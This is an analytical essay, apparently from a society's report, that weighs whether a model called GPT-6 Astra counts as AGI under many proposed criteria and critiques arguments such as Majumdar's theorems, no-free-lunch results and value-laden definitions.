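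The society therefore collected tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed and compared them with the public evidence on Astra. Its list includes Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's universal test, DeepMind's levels, Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, and benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars.

Astra had direct results on newer benchmarks. Besides its ARC-AGI-3 scores, the society lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. OpenAI reported most of these figures itself. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

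For the imitation game, the society had to rely on earlier GPT models. Inferring Astra's performance from theirs is risky because GPT-4.5's success depended heavily on a human persona, and a more capable model might refuse to pose as a person. The same inference is reasonable for most abilities, since newer models are usually better.

The society also relied on earlier models for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from its design. This test is demanding for a program that people wrote line by line, but it may be far too easy for a neural network, because its designers can rarely explain in detail how it produced a particular answer.

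The report also separates Astra from OpenAI's other systems. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The proof was still under independent scrutiny when the society wrote. Even if the proof is correct, finding it is evidence of what OpenAI can build rather than of what Astra can do.

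### An argument that AGI arrived in 2023

Some researchers think AGI arrived three years before the announcement. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains the reasoning in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. The first large language models were barely articulate but already general. Predicting the next word takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, so Agüera y Arcas considers language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability.

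In people, language is more separate from other abilities. Brain damage can take away someone's speech but leave them able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

This position is consistent, but it sets almost no minimum level of performance. DeepMind rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT as only "Emerging AGI" on its grid. Someone who accepts that rating can agree with everything Agüera y Arcas and Norvig observed and still decline to call models AGI until they perform better.

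Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the size of language models and the amount of text they need. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than people and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. Like Chollet, Bach cares about efficiency, but his standard includes everything a model read in training, which ARC-AGI-3 does not count. No human would meet Bach's standard, because it requires a system to be more compact than people and better at learning.

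Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and said it did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is a poor reason to deny that a system is an AGI, because a machine that could do everything an accomplished researcher like Goertzel can do would meet many definitions of the term.

The second complaint is more serious, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* provides some evidence against it. For over a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and Astra then helped reduce it to 186. OpenAI says Astra "helped", so the result doesn't show how much of the creativity was Astra's.

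### Verdicts on Astra

The consultancy Forrester published its criteria a year before applying them, which is unusual. It divides AGI into four stages and concludes that Astra has reached the first, "competent" AGI. During one set of ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra wrote its own software tools, and it learned within a session, though it didn't retain what it learned. But Forrester's first stage only requires a system to act effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which is closer to what most people call narrow AI.

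OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard. An October 2026 article by EconoTimes notes that OpenAI's announcement of Astra included no score on GDPval, its benchmark of paid work, and concludes that Astra's results don't settle whether the model meets the charter's definition.

In the table below, a "published" verdict is one that someone has stated about Astra or about AI systems of the time in general. An "inferred" verdict follows from the criterion's terms and the available evidence, but no source has stated it.

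| Criterion | Verdict on Astra | Evidence | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forrester's first stage | Published: met (Forrester) | Built its own tools; learned within a session | Evidence of connected tasks over several days, which this stage requires |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people | Published: not claimed (ARC Prize) | Near-perfect or 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Noisy, open-ended tasks |
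| OpenAI's charter | Published: open (EconoTimes) | 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work | GDPval, whole jobs and physical work |
| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Published: not met (Marcus, in *On Progress Toward AGI*) | Marcus knew of no AI that had done any | Attempts at the tasks by Astra |
| Breadth alone | Inferred: met | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accepted much weaker models | A minimum level |
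| Five-minute Turing test | Inferred: probably met | GPT-4.5 met Turing's threshold | Conversations with Astra |
| Sensitivity criterion | Inferred: met if the worlds differ before training | A different world would have produced different training text | The swap test, for later differences |
| DeepMind's Competent level | Inferred: open | Strong results in mathematics and software | Comparison with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks |
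| Legg's minimal AGI | Inferred: probably not met | Its successor repeatedly failed some simple questions | Months of searching by teams with full access |
| 100% on the human-ability battery | Inferred: not met without notes | Nothing it learns lasts beyond a session | A score for Astra |
| Bennett's artificial scientist | Inferred: not shown | Helped prove new results about primes | Long research projects, including experiments |
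| Universal intelligence; perplexity | Inferred: no verdict possible | Neither has a threshold for AGI | A threshold, and a computable form of universal intelligence |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Inferred: not met | People run the factories and power plants it depends on | Automation of the whole supply chain |

Astra clearly meets only the criteria that require little beyond breadth or set a low level. Running existing tests could remove much of the uncertainty in the other rows. OpenAI could run GDPval, and anyone with access to Astra could try the battery that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Testing can't settle the dispute between people who count a barely competent general system as AGI and people who require the abilities of a well-educated adult, because they could agree on every score and still disagree about the definition.

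Several rows depend on whether notes count as part of the system. Astra can keep notes in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and search its earlier work there. If notes count, Astra could score points for long-term memory on the battery, and learning that lasts from one session to the next becomes much easier to achieve. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in its weights or on a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it learns from its users and adapts to their needs. This view is reasonable and favors Astra, but anyone who holds it should test whether the notes work as well as a person's memory over several months. No result in the table shows that they do.

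### Whether one criterion implies another

Meeting one criterion rarely guarantees meeting another, so a single test usually can't serve for both. Four imaginary or ordinary systems illustrate this.

The first is a machine that could learn any skill as quickly as a person but started running only this morning. The second has stored enough skills to outperform people at most paid work but can't learn anything new. The third is a recorder that stores everything around it and does nothing else. The fourth is a well-educated adult, assumed to have no serious gaps. For the sensitivity criterion, the table includes only differences in the world that begin after the system comes into existence.

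| System | Sensitive to differences | Learns as efficiently as people | Has an educated adult's abilities | Outperforms people at most paid work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast learner on its first day | No | Yes | No | No |
| Worker with stored skills | No | No | No | Yes |
| Recorder | Yes | No | No | No |
| Well-educated adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The table contains counterexamples to ten of the twelve possible implications between the four criteria. For instance, the recorder is a counterexample to the claim that sensitivity implies the ability to do paid work, and the worker is a counterexample to the converse.

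The other two start from an adult's abilities, which imply some sensitivity to surroundings but not human efficiency at learning every skill. One task in the battery is to name someone the system met yesterday, so a system with a full score must be sensitive to at least some differences in its surroundings. It must also be able to learn, but it could remember names and work out the rule in a card-sorting task and still need ten years to learn a trade that takes a person two.

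AIXI is an extreme case of the fast learner. It has the highest possible universal intelligence score before it has observed anything, when it doesn't yet have the knowledge to do specific tasks such as filling in a tax return. The worker with stored skills would score poorly on the same measure if its skills were useless in most computable environments.

Some of the missing implications hold if the system has more time. With a body and a normal education, the fast learner could qualify for any job a person can learn. If it needed a month for each of 1,000 occupations, one copy would take 83 years to learn them all, while 1,000 copies could learn one each in a month. Together the copies would cover most paid work, but no single copy would be broadly skilled. The charter also requires a system to outperform people at work, and matching them at learning doesn't guarantee that.

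If the worker with stored skills covers 80% of paid work at first and a tenth of what it can do becomes obsolete each year, its share after five years is $0.8 \times 0.9^5 \approx 47\%$, too little to meet the charter's definition. To keep meeting the definition for decades, a system would need some way to learn, or developers who kept retraining it. If developers retrained it, the learning would belong to the system and its developers together.

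Theorems about world models show that a system must have accurate information about how an environment works if it succeeds at enough long goals there. The worker with stored skills can meet this condition because its designers may have built the information in, so its success doesn't imply that it would notice if the environment changed.

### Scores that rise together

Criteria that don't imply one another can still be correlated in practice. In humans, scores on most mental tests are positively correlated, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a general factor, a single number that partly predicts a person's score on each test. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analyzed 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, and found that their scores were also positively correlated and fitted a general factor. Models with more parameters tended to score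 higher on this factor.

In a 2023 study of 29 models on 27 tasks, Ryan Burnell and colleagues reached a more qualified conclusion. Three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling) explained the scores better than one. The two results are compatible, because distinct abilities can be correlated. Both studies predate today's models, and neither covers the long tasks that matter most for paid work.

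A correlation across hundreds of models of very different sizes can also disappear among the best ones, for the same reason that height predicts basketball skill better in a whole school than in a professional team where everyone is tall. In OpenAI's comparison of Astra with five other models, three coding benchmarks have a score for every model.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | DeepSWE v1.1 |
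| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 53.3% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 47.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 50.9% | 67.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | 53.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 53.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% | 43.6% | 73.8% |

The rank correlation of these scores is 0.49 between Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode, 0.03 between Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, and −0.20 between FrontierCode and DeepSWE. Six models are far too few for precise estimates, and some score differences are tiny. Still, Gemini 3.8 Flash comes last on Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode but second on DeepSWE, so among leading models, a good result on one coding test is weak evidence of a good result on another.

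Broader measures can also rank the same models differently. Astra scores 61.2 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, slightly below Claude Opus 5 at 63.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. But on ARC-AGI-3, Astra is far ahead of Opus 5, even with the standard harness.

Even a strong general factor wouldn't show that any model is generally intelligent. If 100 companies each sold a bundle of ten separate programs, one for chess, one for translation and so on, and richer companies spent more on all ten, the scores would rise together almost perfectly across companies, though every program was narrow. In real models, the common cause could be size, the amount of training or a shared reasoning ability, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

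In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that people who claim AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. A general factor partly answers this objection, because it gives us reason to expect that a model that does well on many tests will do well on another similar test. It provides much less support for predictions about a different kind of task, such as managing a project for six months.

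Correlations also don't depend on how high the scores are. If every model's score on a cooking test fell by 90%, the test's correlations with other tests would stay the same, even though none of the models could cook. If all the models scored zero on a test of lasting memory, factor analysis would not reveal that weakness, just as it does not reveal abilities that all people share.

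## Arguments that no single criterion can work

Different criteria can give different results for a system such as Astra. Some writers argue that searching for a better criterion is hopeless, either because what people want from one is mathematically impossible or because the idea of general intelligence is flawed.

### AGI relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the mathematical case in most detail. On this account, an agent $A$ is never an AGI on its own, but only relative to four other things:

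$$\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, D, \Pi, B).$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of tasks, $D$ is the probability of drawing each task, $\Pi$ is a rule that scores performance from 0 to 1, and $B$ is a budget that limits computation, memory, practice, time and tool use.

The agent has to meet nine conditions. It must succeed at most tasks (breadth), become competent at a new task after limited practice (adaptivity), do better on fresh tasks after practicing others (transfer), handle combinations of tasks it can do separately, and cope with small changes to a task. It must also pursue high-level goals, benefit from tools, judge how likely it is to succeed, and respect constraints such as safety rules. The breadth condition is

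$$\Pr_{\tau \sim D}\big[\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

With $\theta = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the agent has to score at least 0.8 on 95% of the tasks it draws.

A thermostat fails because practice doesn't improve it, and the giant lookup table fails because it exceeds any realistic memory budget. A language model with fixed weights could pass if its memory counts as part of the system, which Majumdar allows. Overconfident people would fail the condition on judging their own chances. Even a system that gets full marks without tools would fail the condition on tools, because tools have to raise its average score. A chess engine meets the breadth condition if $D$ contains only chess positions, because the formula doesn't require varied tasks.

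### What the theorems prove

Majumdar's first result is that generality always depends on the distribution of tasks. A system that can do everything except thread a needle is not an AGI under a distribution that contains only needle-threading. The result is correct, and it is a good reason to ask anyone who announces AGI which tasks they mean. Majumdar calls AGI timelines "category errors" on the same grounds, though forecasting questions that list their tasks, such as those on Metaculus, largely avoid the problem.

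Majumdar proves that a system's lowest possible average score, over all distributions on a finite list of tasks, equals its score on its worst task. A criterion that requires a pass on every task therefore doesn't depend on the distribution. The requirement of 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery is one such criterion. Majumdar rejects these criteria partly because adding one impossible task would make every system fail. That is a serious problem for an open-ended list but not for a fixed one, although someone still has to choose the fixed list.

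Majumdar also says that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make a system lose its status. The proof moves some probability onto a task that the system fails, but this is certain to break the breadth condition only if the amount moved exceeds the tolerance $\delta$. Suppose the tolerance is 5% and the system currently fails 1% of the time. Moving less than four percentage points of probability then cannot push its failure rate over the limit. A system exactly at the limit could lose its status through a tiny change, but the same is true of any threshold, such as 38 °C for a fever.

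A single rare task can make a system fail the condition on judging its own chances, though Majumdar's proof doesn't use this condition. The condition has to hold for every range of confidence, however narrow. Suppose a system is 93.7% confident about one obscure task, fails it, and is never exactly that confident about any other task. Even if the task comes up only once in a billion draws, the system is always wrong when it is 93.7% confident. Using wide ranges, such as 90% to 100%, would mostly solve this.

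The result on transfer compares an agent's average score on $n$ practice tasks with its true average on tasks from the same distribution. On average, the two differ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}},$$

where $I$ is how much information the trained agent carries about the particular tasks it practiced on (in nats, units of about 1.44 bits). With 1,000 practice tasks and 5 nats, the limit is 0.1. Majumdar concludes that when $I$ is small, gains during practice can't reliably show that the agent has learned something general. The formula supports the opposite conclusion. An agent that carries little information about the practice tasks can't have memorized their answers, so its practice score is a better guide to its true ability.

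An appendix gives another bound, which would limit transfer itself, but it can't be right. This bound depends on how much information the practice tasks give about which task comes next. If the tasks are independent random draws, they give none, and the bound implies that practice never helps. Yet solving a hundred crosswords does make people better at the next one, even if an editor picks it at random. Neither bound shows how far a system can apply what it has learned to new kinds of task.

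### Rice's theorem

Majumdar's most ambitious result is that no computable procedure can certify AGI both soundly (approving only AGIs) and completely (approving every AGI).

The argument uses a theorem that Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s about what programs do, rather than what their code looks like. If some programs have a certain behavior and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behavior.

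The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier discovery that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A perfect AGI checker would make this possible. Given a program $G$ that is an AGI and any other program $Q$, we could build a new program that first runs $Q$ and then, if $Q$ stops, behaves exactly like $G$. If $Q$ stops, the new program is an AGI that starts late. If $Q$ runs forever, the new program never does anything, so it isn't an AGI. The checker's verdict would therefore reveal whether $Q$ stops, which contradicts Turing's result, so a perfect checker can't exist.

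*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues more directly that no program can verify, for every AI model, whether it acts according to given values. For any proposed verifier, the paper constructs a model that contains a copy of the verifier, uses it to check itself, and then does the opposite of the verdict.

Rice's theorem is true, but Majumdar applies it to agents that all have a limited budget, and the proof above needs a program that can run forever. If a harness stops every agent after a million steps, a checker can run the agent for that long and see what it does. For a finite list of tasks, the checker can in principle repeat this for every task and every random choice the agent might make, so Rice's theorem does not rule out such a check.

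In practice, such an exhaustive check could take far too long. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that an algorithm can check one fixed, finite system, though doing so may be impractical. No algorithm can, in general, establish that a property holds for all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita is concerned with safety, but the distinction also matters here, because people want to know whether Astra is an AGI, not whether every possible machine is. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise says that such limits don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

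Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safety property will survive when a system modifies itself. For AGI, it makes sense to attach each verdict to a particular version and test again after major changes. This also weakens Majumdar's claim that self-improving systems can't rely on certifying their own generality, because a system considering one successor only has to judge that successor, not every possible program.

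Rice's theorem also allows proofs about individual programs. For example, a program that only prints "hello" is provably not an AGI. A checker could answer yes or no when it finds a proof and "unknown" otherwise, which would make it incomplete but never wrong.

Statistical tests are a more practical option for large systems. If a system fails a share $\varepsilon$ of tasks, the probability that $n$ random tasks include at least one failure is

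$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and $n = 59$, this is about 95%. So if a system passes 59 tasks drawn at random from a stated distribution, testers can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than 5% of such tasks. The formula comes from Majumdar's proof that no finite set of observations can settle whether a system is an AGI under every possible distribution. That conclusion is reasonable for borderline cases, since no short test can distinguish a failure rate of 4.99% from one of 5.01%. But testers can still recognize a system that is clearly above or below the threshold.

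### No free lunch

Majumdar also uses the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that general learning is impossible. These theorems show that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms do equally well on average.

Suppose three lights come on one after another, each red or green, and a learner has to predict the third color after seeing the first two. A learner that always expects the second color to repeat is right in four of the eight possible sequences, and so is one that always expects it to change. If all eight sequences are equally likely, seeing the first two lights does not help the learner predict the third.

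But if everything is equally likely, an average over all sequences is mostly an average over noise. Fewer than one in a thousand sequences of 1,000 bits have a description more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that the theorems would make general learning futile, which contradicts our experience of a highly structured world.

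*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that some algorithms do better than others on average if simpler problems get more weight. It also describes algorithms that do very well on all structured classification problems, though computers can only approach them in the limit. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real learning problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it.

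*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) doesn't dispute this, but asks what makes a problem simple. The same question arises when choosing the reference machine for universal intelligence. The paper answers that nobody can be sure its universal predictor will be accurate, but no realistic alternative would do much better.

The no-free-lunch theorems refute the claim that a system could learn well whatever the world was like, but they don't count against a criterion that specifies which problems matter.

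### If people are specialists too

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that generality is the wrong goal because even people don't have it. They write that we feel general because we don't notice what we can't do. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, such as walking and recognizing objects, but we can't navigate by echo as bats do. We consider Magnus Carlsen brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and ordinary computers play far better.

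Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition of the field's goal to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they reject the best-known definitions of AGI for failing at least one of these requirements. In their view, definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent because they call something general that isn't. This is mostly an objection to the name. Jellyfish aren't fish, but biologists can still say exactly which animals are jellyfish. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a misleading name for a whole field's goal could make researchers imitate people unnecessarily. That is a good reason to choose a better name, but it doesn't show that the criterion is inexact.

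One objection is that universal intelligence is infeasible because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. But Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't require a system to do so, since it sets no minimum score.

As an alternative, Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast it learns. Like Bennett, they put adaptation first, but they don't expect one design to be best at everything. They doubt that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry could fold proteins as well as a specialist. It might if it could call on a specialist program, much as people use calculators, and they accept that a system with specialized parts could do this.

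Goldfeder and colleagues' definition has some of the faults they find in others. Many people play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and no system can beat perfect play, so no system can exceed humans at *every* task they can do. Comparing learning speeds also requires a list of tasks. If one system learns chess in an hour and contract law in a hundred, and another does the reverse, which is faster overall depends on how much each subject counts. They also leave it to others to define which tasks outside the human range are useful.

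Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain extremely general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have too little of these to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but most of the problems brains can't handle are of no interest. For example, there are $2^{1024}$ ways to assign "yes" or "no" to every setting of ten switches, and nearly all of them are arbitrary lists. Being unable to memorize such lists is a poor reason to call people narrow.

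A criterion that lets a system pass "with enough time and memory" is too generous, because an old home computer with unlimited memory could also compute anything computable if someone wrote the program. A useful criterion has to specify how much time, memory and help a system gets, as Majumdar also asks.

### Values in definitions

Some concepts describe and evaluate at the same time. When we call someone healthy, for example, we are partly saying that their body is working as it should. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that intelligence is such a concept, so every definition of AGI involves judgments about what is worth doing.

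Critics of a single criterion find value judgments in choices that look technical. OpenAI's charter counts only economically valuable work. DeepMind's levels exclude physical tasks, although these are no harder to measure than mental ones. Most tests examine one system working alone, though firms and communities also solve problems. And if intelligence is only the ability to achieve goals, a machine that skillfully turned the world into paperclips would count as highly intelligent, even if it couldn't recognize that this was a terrible goal.

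Agreeing on a shared standard wouldn't make these choices neutral. Once institutions adopt a measure, they organize money and work around it, which makes it harder to replace, as has happened with university rankings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also point out that the best standard for assessing risks may differ from the best one for measuring progress.

This argument applies to every criterion, however carefully stated. But a criterion can depend on values and still be exact. Countries weigh safety against freedom when they set a legal blood alcohol limit for drivers, and they choose different limits. A blood test can still settle whether a driver is over the limit, and someone who thinks the limit is too strict can accept the result.

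Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people AI will affect to help define its goals. They don't think publishing the reasons for a definition is enough, because few people have the expertise to work out what the alternatives would mean for them. As an example, they cite the United Nations climate panel, where 89% of government reviews of the summary for policymakers came from developed countries. They mention elected representatives and citizens' assemblies as ways to give people a voice without a referendum on every question.

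These are reasonable ways to choose a threshold with legal consequences, such as one that would require a company to get outside approval before training a stronger model. They are less useful for checking whether a memory test measures memory. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues agree that such decisions also need experts.

### A destination that blurs on approach

In a 2026 post, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued that the term AGI, which she describes as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, is now almost useless. When AI could only do things like filter spam or read zip codes, the differences between these ideas hardly mattered, because the term still pointed in a clear direction. If AI had then improved as evenly as a child going through school, one system might have met most of the definitions at about the same time. Instead, AI became superhuman at some things while remaining poor at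 others, so a system can meet one definition years before another.

Toner thinks the term "AGI" may have stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general but in most ways not at a human level. By early 2026, some serious people said AGI had arrived, while others expected it to take another decade or more.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has made a similar comparison, with a drive from Edinburgh to London. The driver knows which way to go at the start, but near the end it becomes unclear whether the car is already "in London", because the suburbs begin long before the center. This doesn't mean that the driver was wrong to aim for London or hasn't made progress. Large destinations normally have vague boundaries, so the vagueness is only weak evidence that the destination doesn't exist.

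Toner and Irving can both be right, because the term "AGI" was useful for setting a direction but is poorly suited to declaring that the goal has been reached. Toner recommends naming more specific milestones and explaining why they matter. These could include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, AI that no longer needs people for energy or chips, or AI that deserves moral consideration.

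These milestones are clearer, but they need criteria too. If AI does all the research at a company but a person still approves the budget, people could disagree about whether the research is fully automated. Toner also suggests using "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, because such AI is still distant enough for the term to indicate a direction. By the same reasoning, the term will become vague as AI gets closer to that level.

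AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* goes further, arguing that reaching AGI, on any definition, wouldn't suddenly change what AI can do or how it affects the world, and would have no implications for businesses or policymakers. The first claim may well be right, but the second goes too far, because people can attach consequences to a threshold even if nothing changes suddenly there. Many countries let people vote from their eighteenth birthday, though they don't become much wiser that day. Similarly, under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft before April 2026, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft.

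### Exact criteria for a stated purpose

Several exact criteria for AGI could serve different purposes without any of them being the true one. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, suggests that the point of a definition is to pick out an important concept, and different concepts are important for different decisions. Similarly, Greater London has an exact boundary, and so does the much smaller zone in which drivers pay a congestion charge, but neither is the true edge of London.

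Suppose a government wants to start a retraining program once AI can cheaply do most of the office work in its country. It could draw 1,000 tasks at random from the previous year's office work, allow each system $20 per task, and pass a system if clients accept at least 90% of its results. If they accepted 930, the system's acceptance rate across all of that year's office work would very probably be above 90%.

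This criterion specifies the tasks, their frequencies, the scoring rule and the budget, so it meets Majumdar's main demand. Neither Rice's theorem nor the no-free-lunch theorems would stop anyone from applying it, since it is applied to one system at a time, on tasks that are far from arbitrary. It doesn't matter that people are specialists, because meeting the criterion doesn't imply generality in the abstract. The government also wouldn't have to call the result AGI. These arguments count only against criteria, or claims of AGI, that leave out such details.

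Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' argument still applies. Someone could fairly ask why the government counts office work but not the work of caring for relatives, and every other criterion would face a similar question. Every test on a sample of tasks also leaves some chance of error, which the government can reduce by using more tasks.

The same criterion would be useless to a government that wanted to know whether AI could survive without people.
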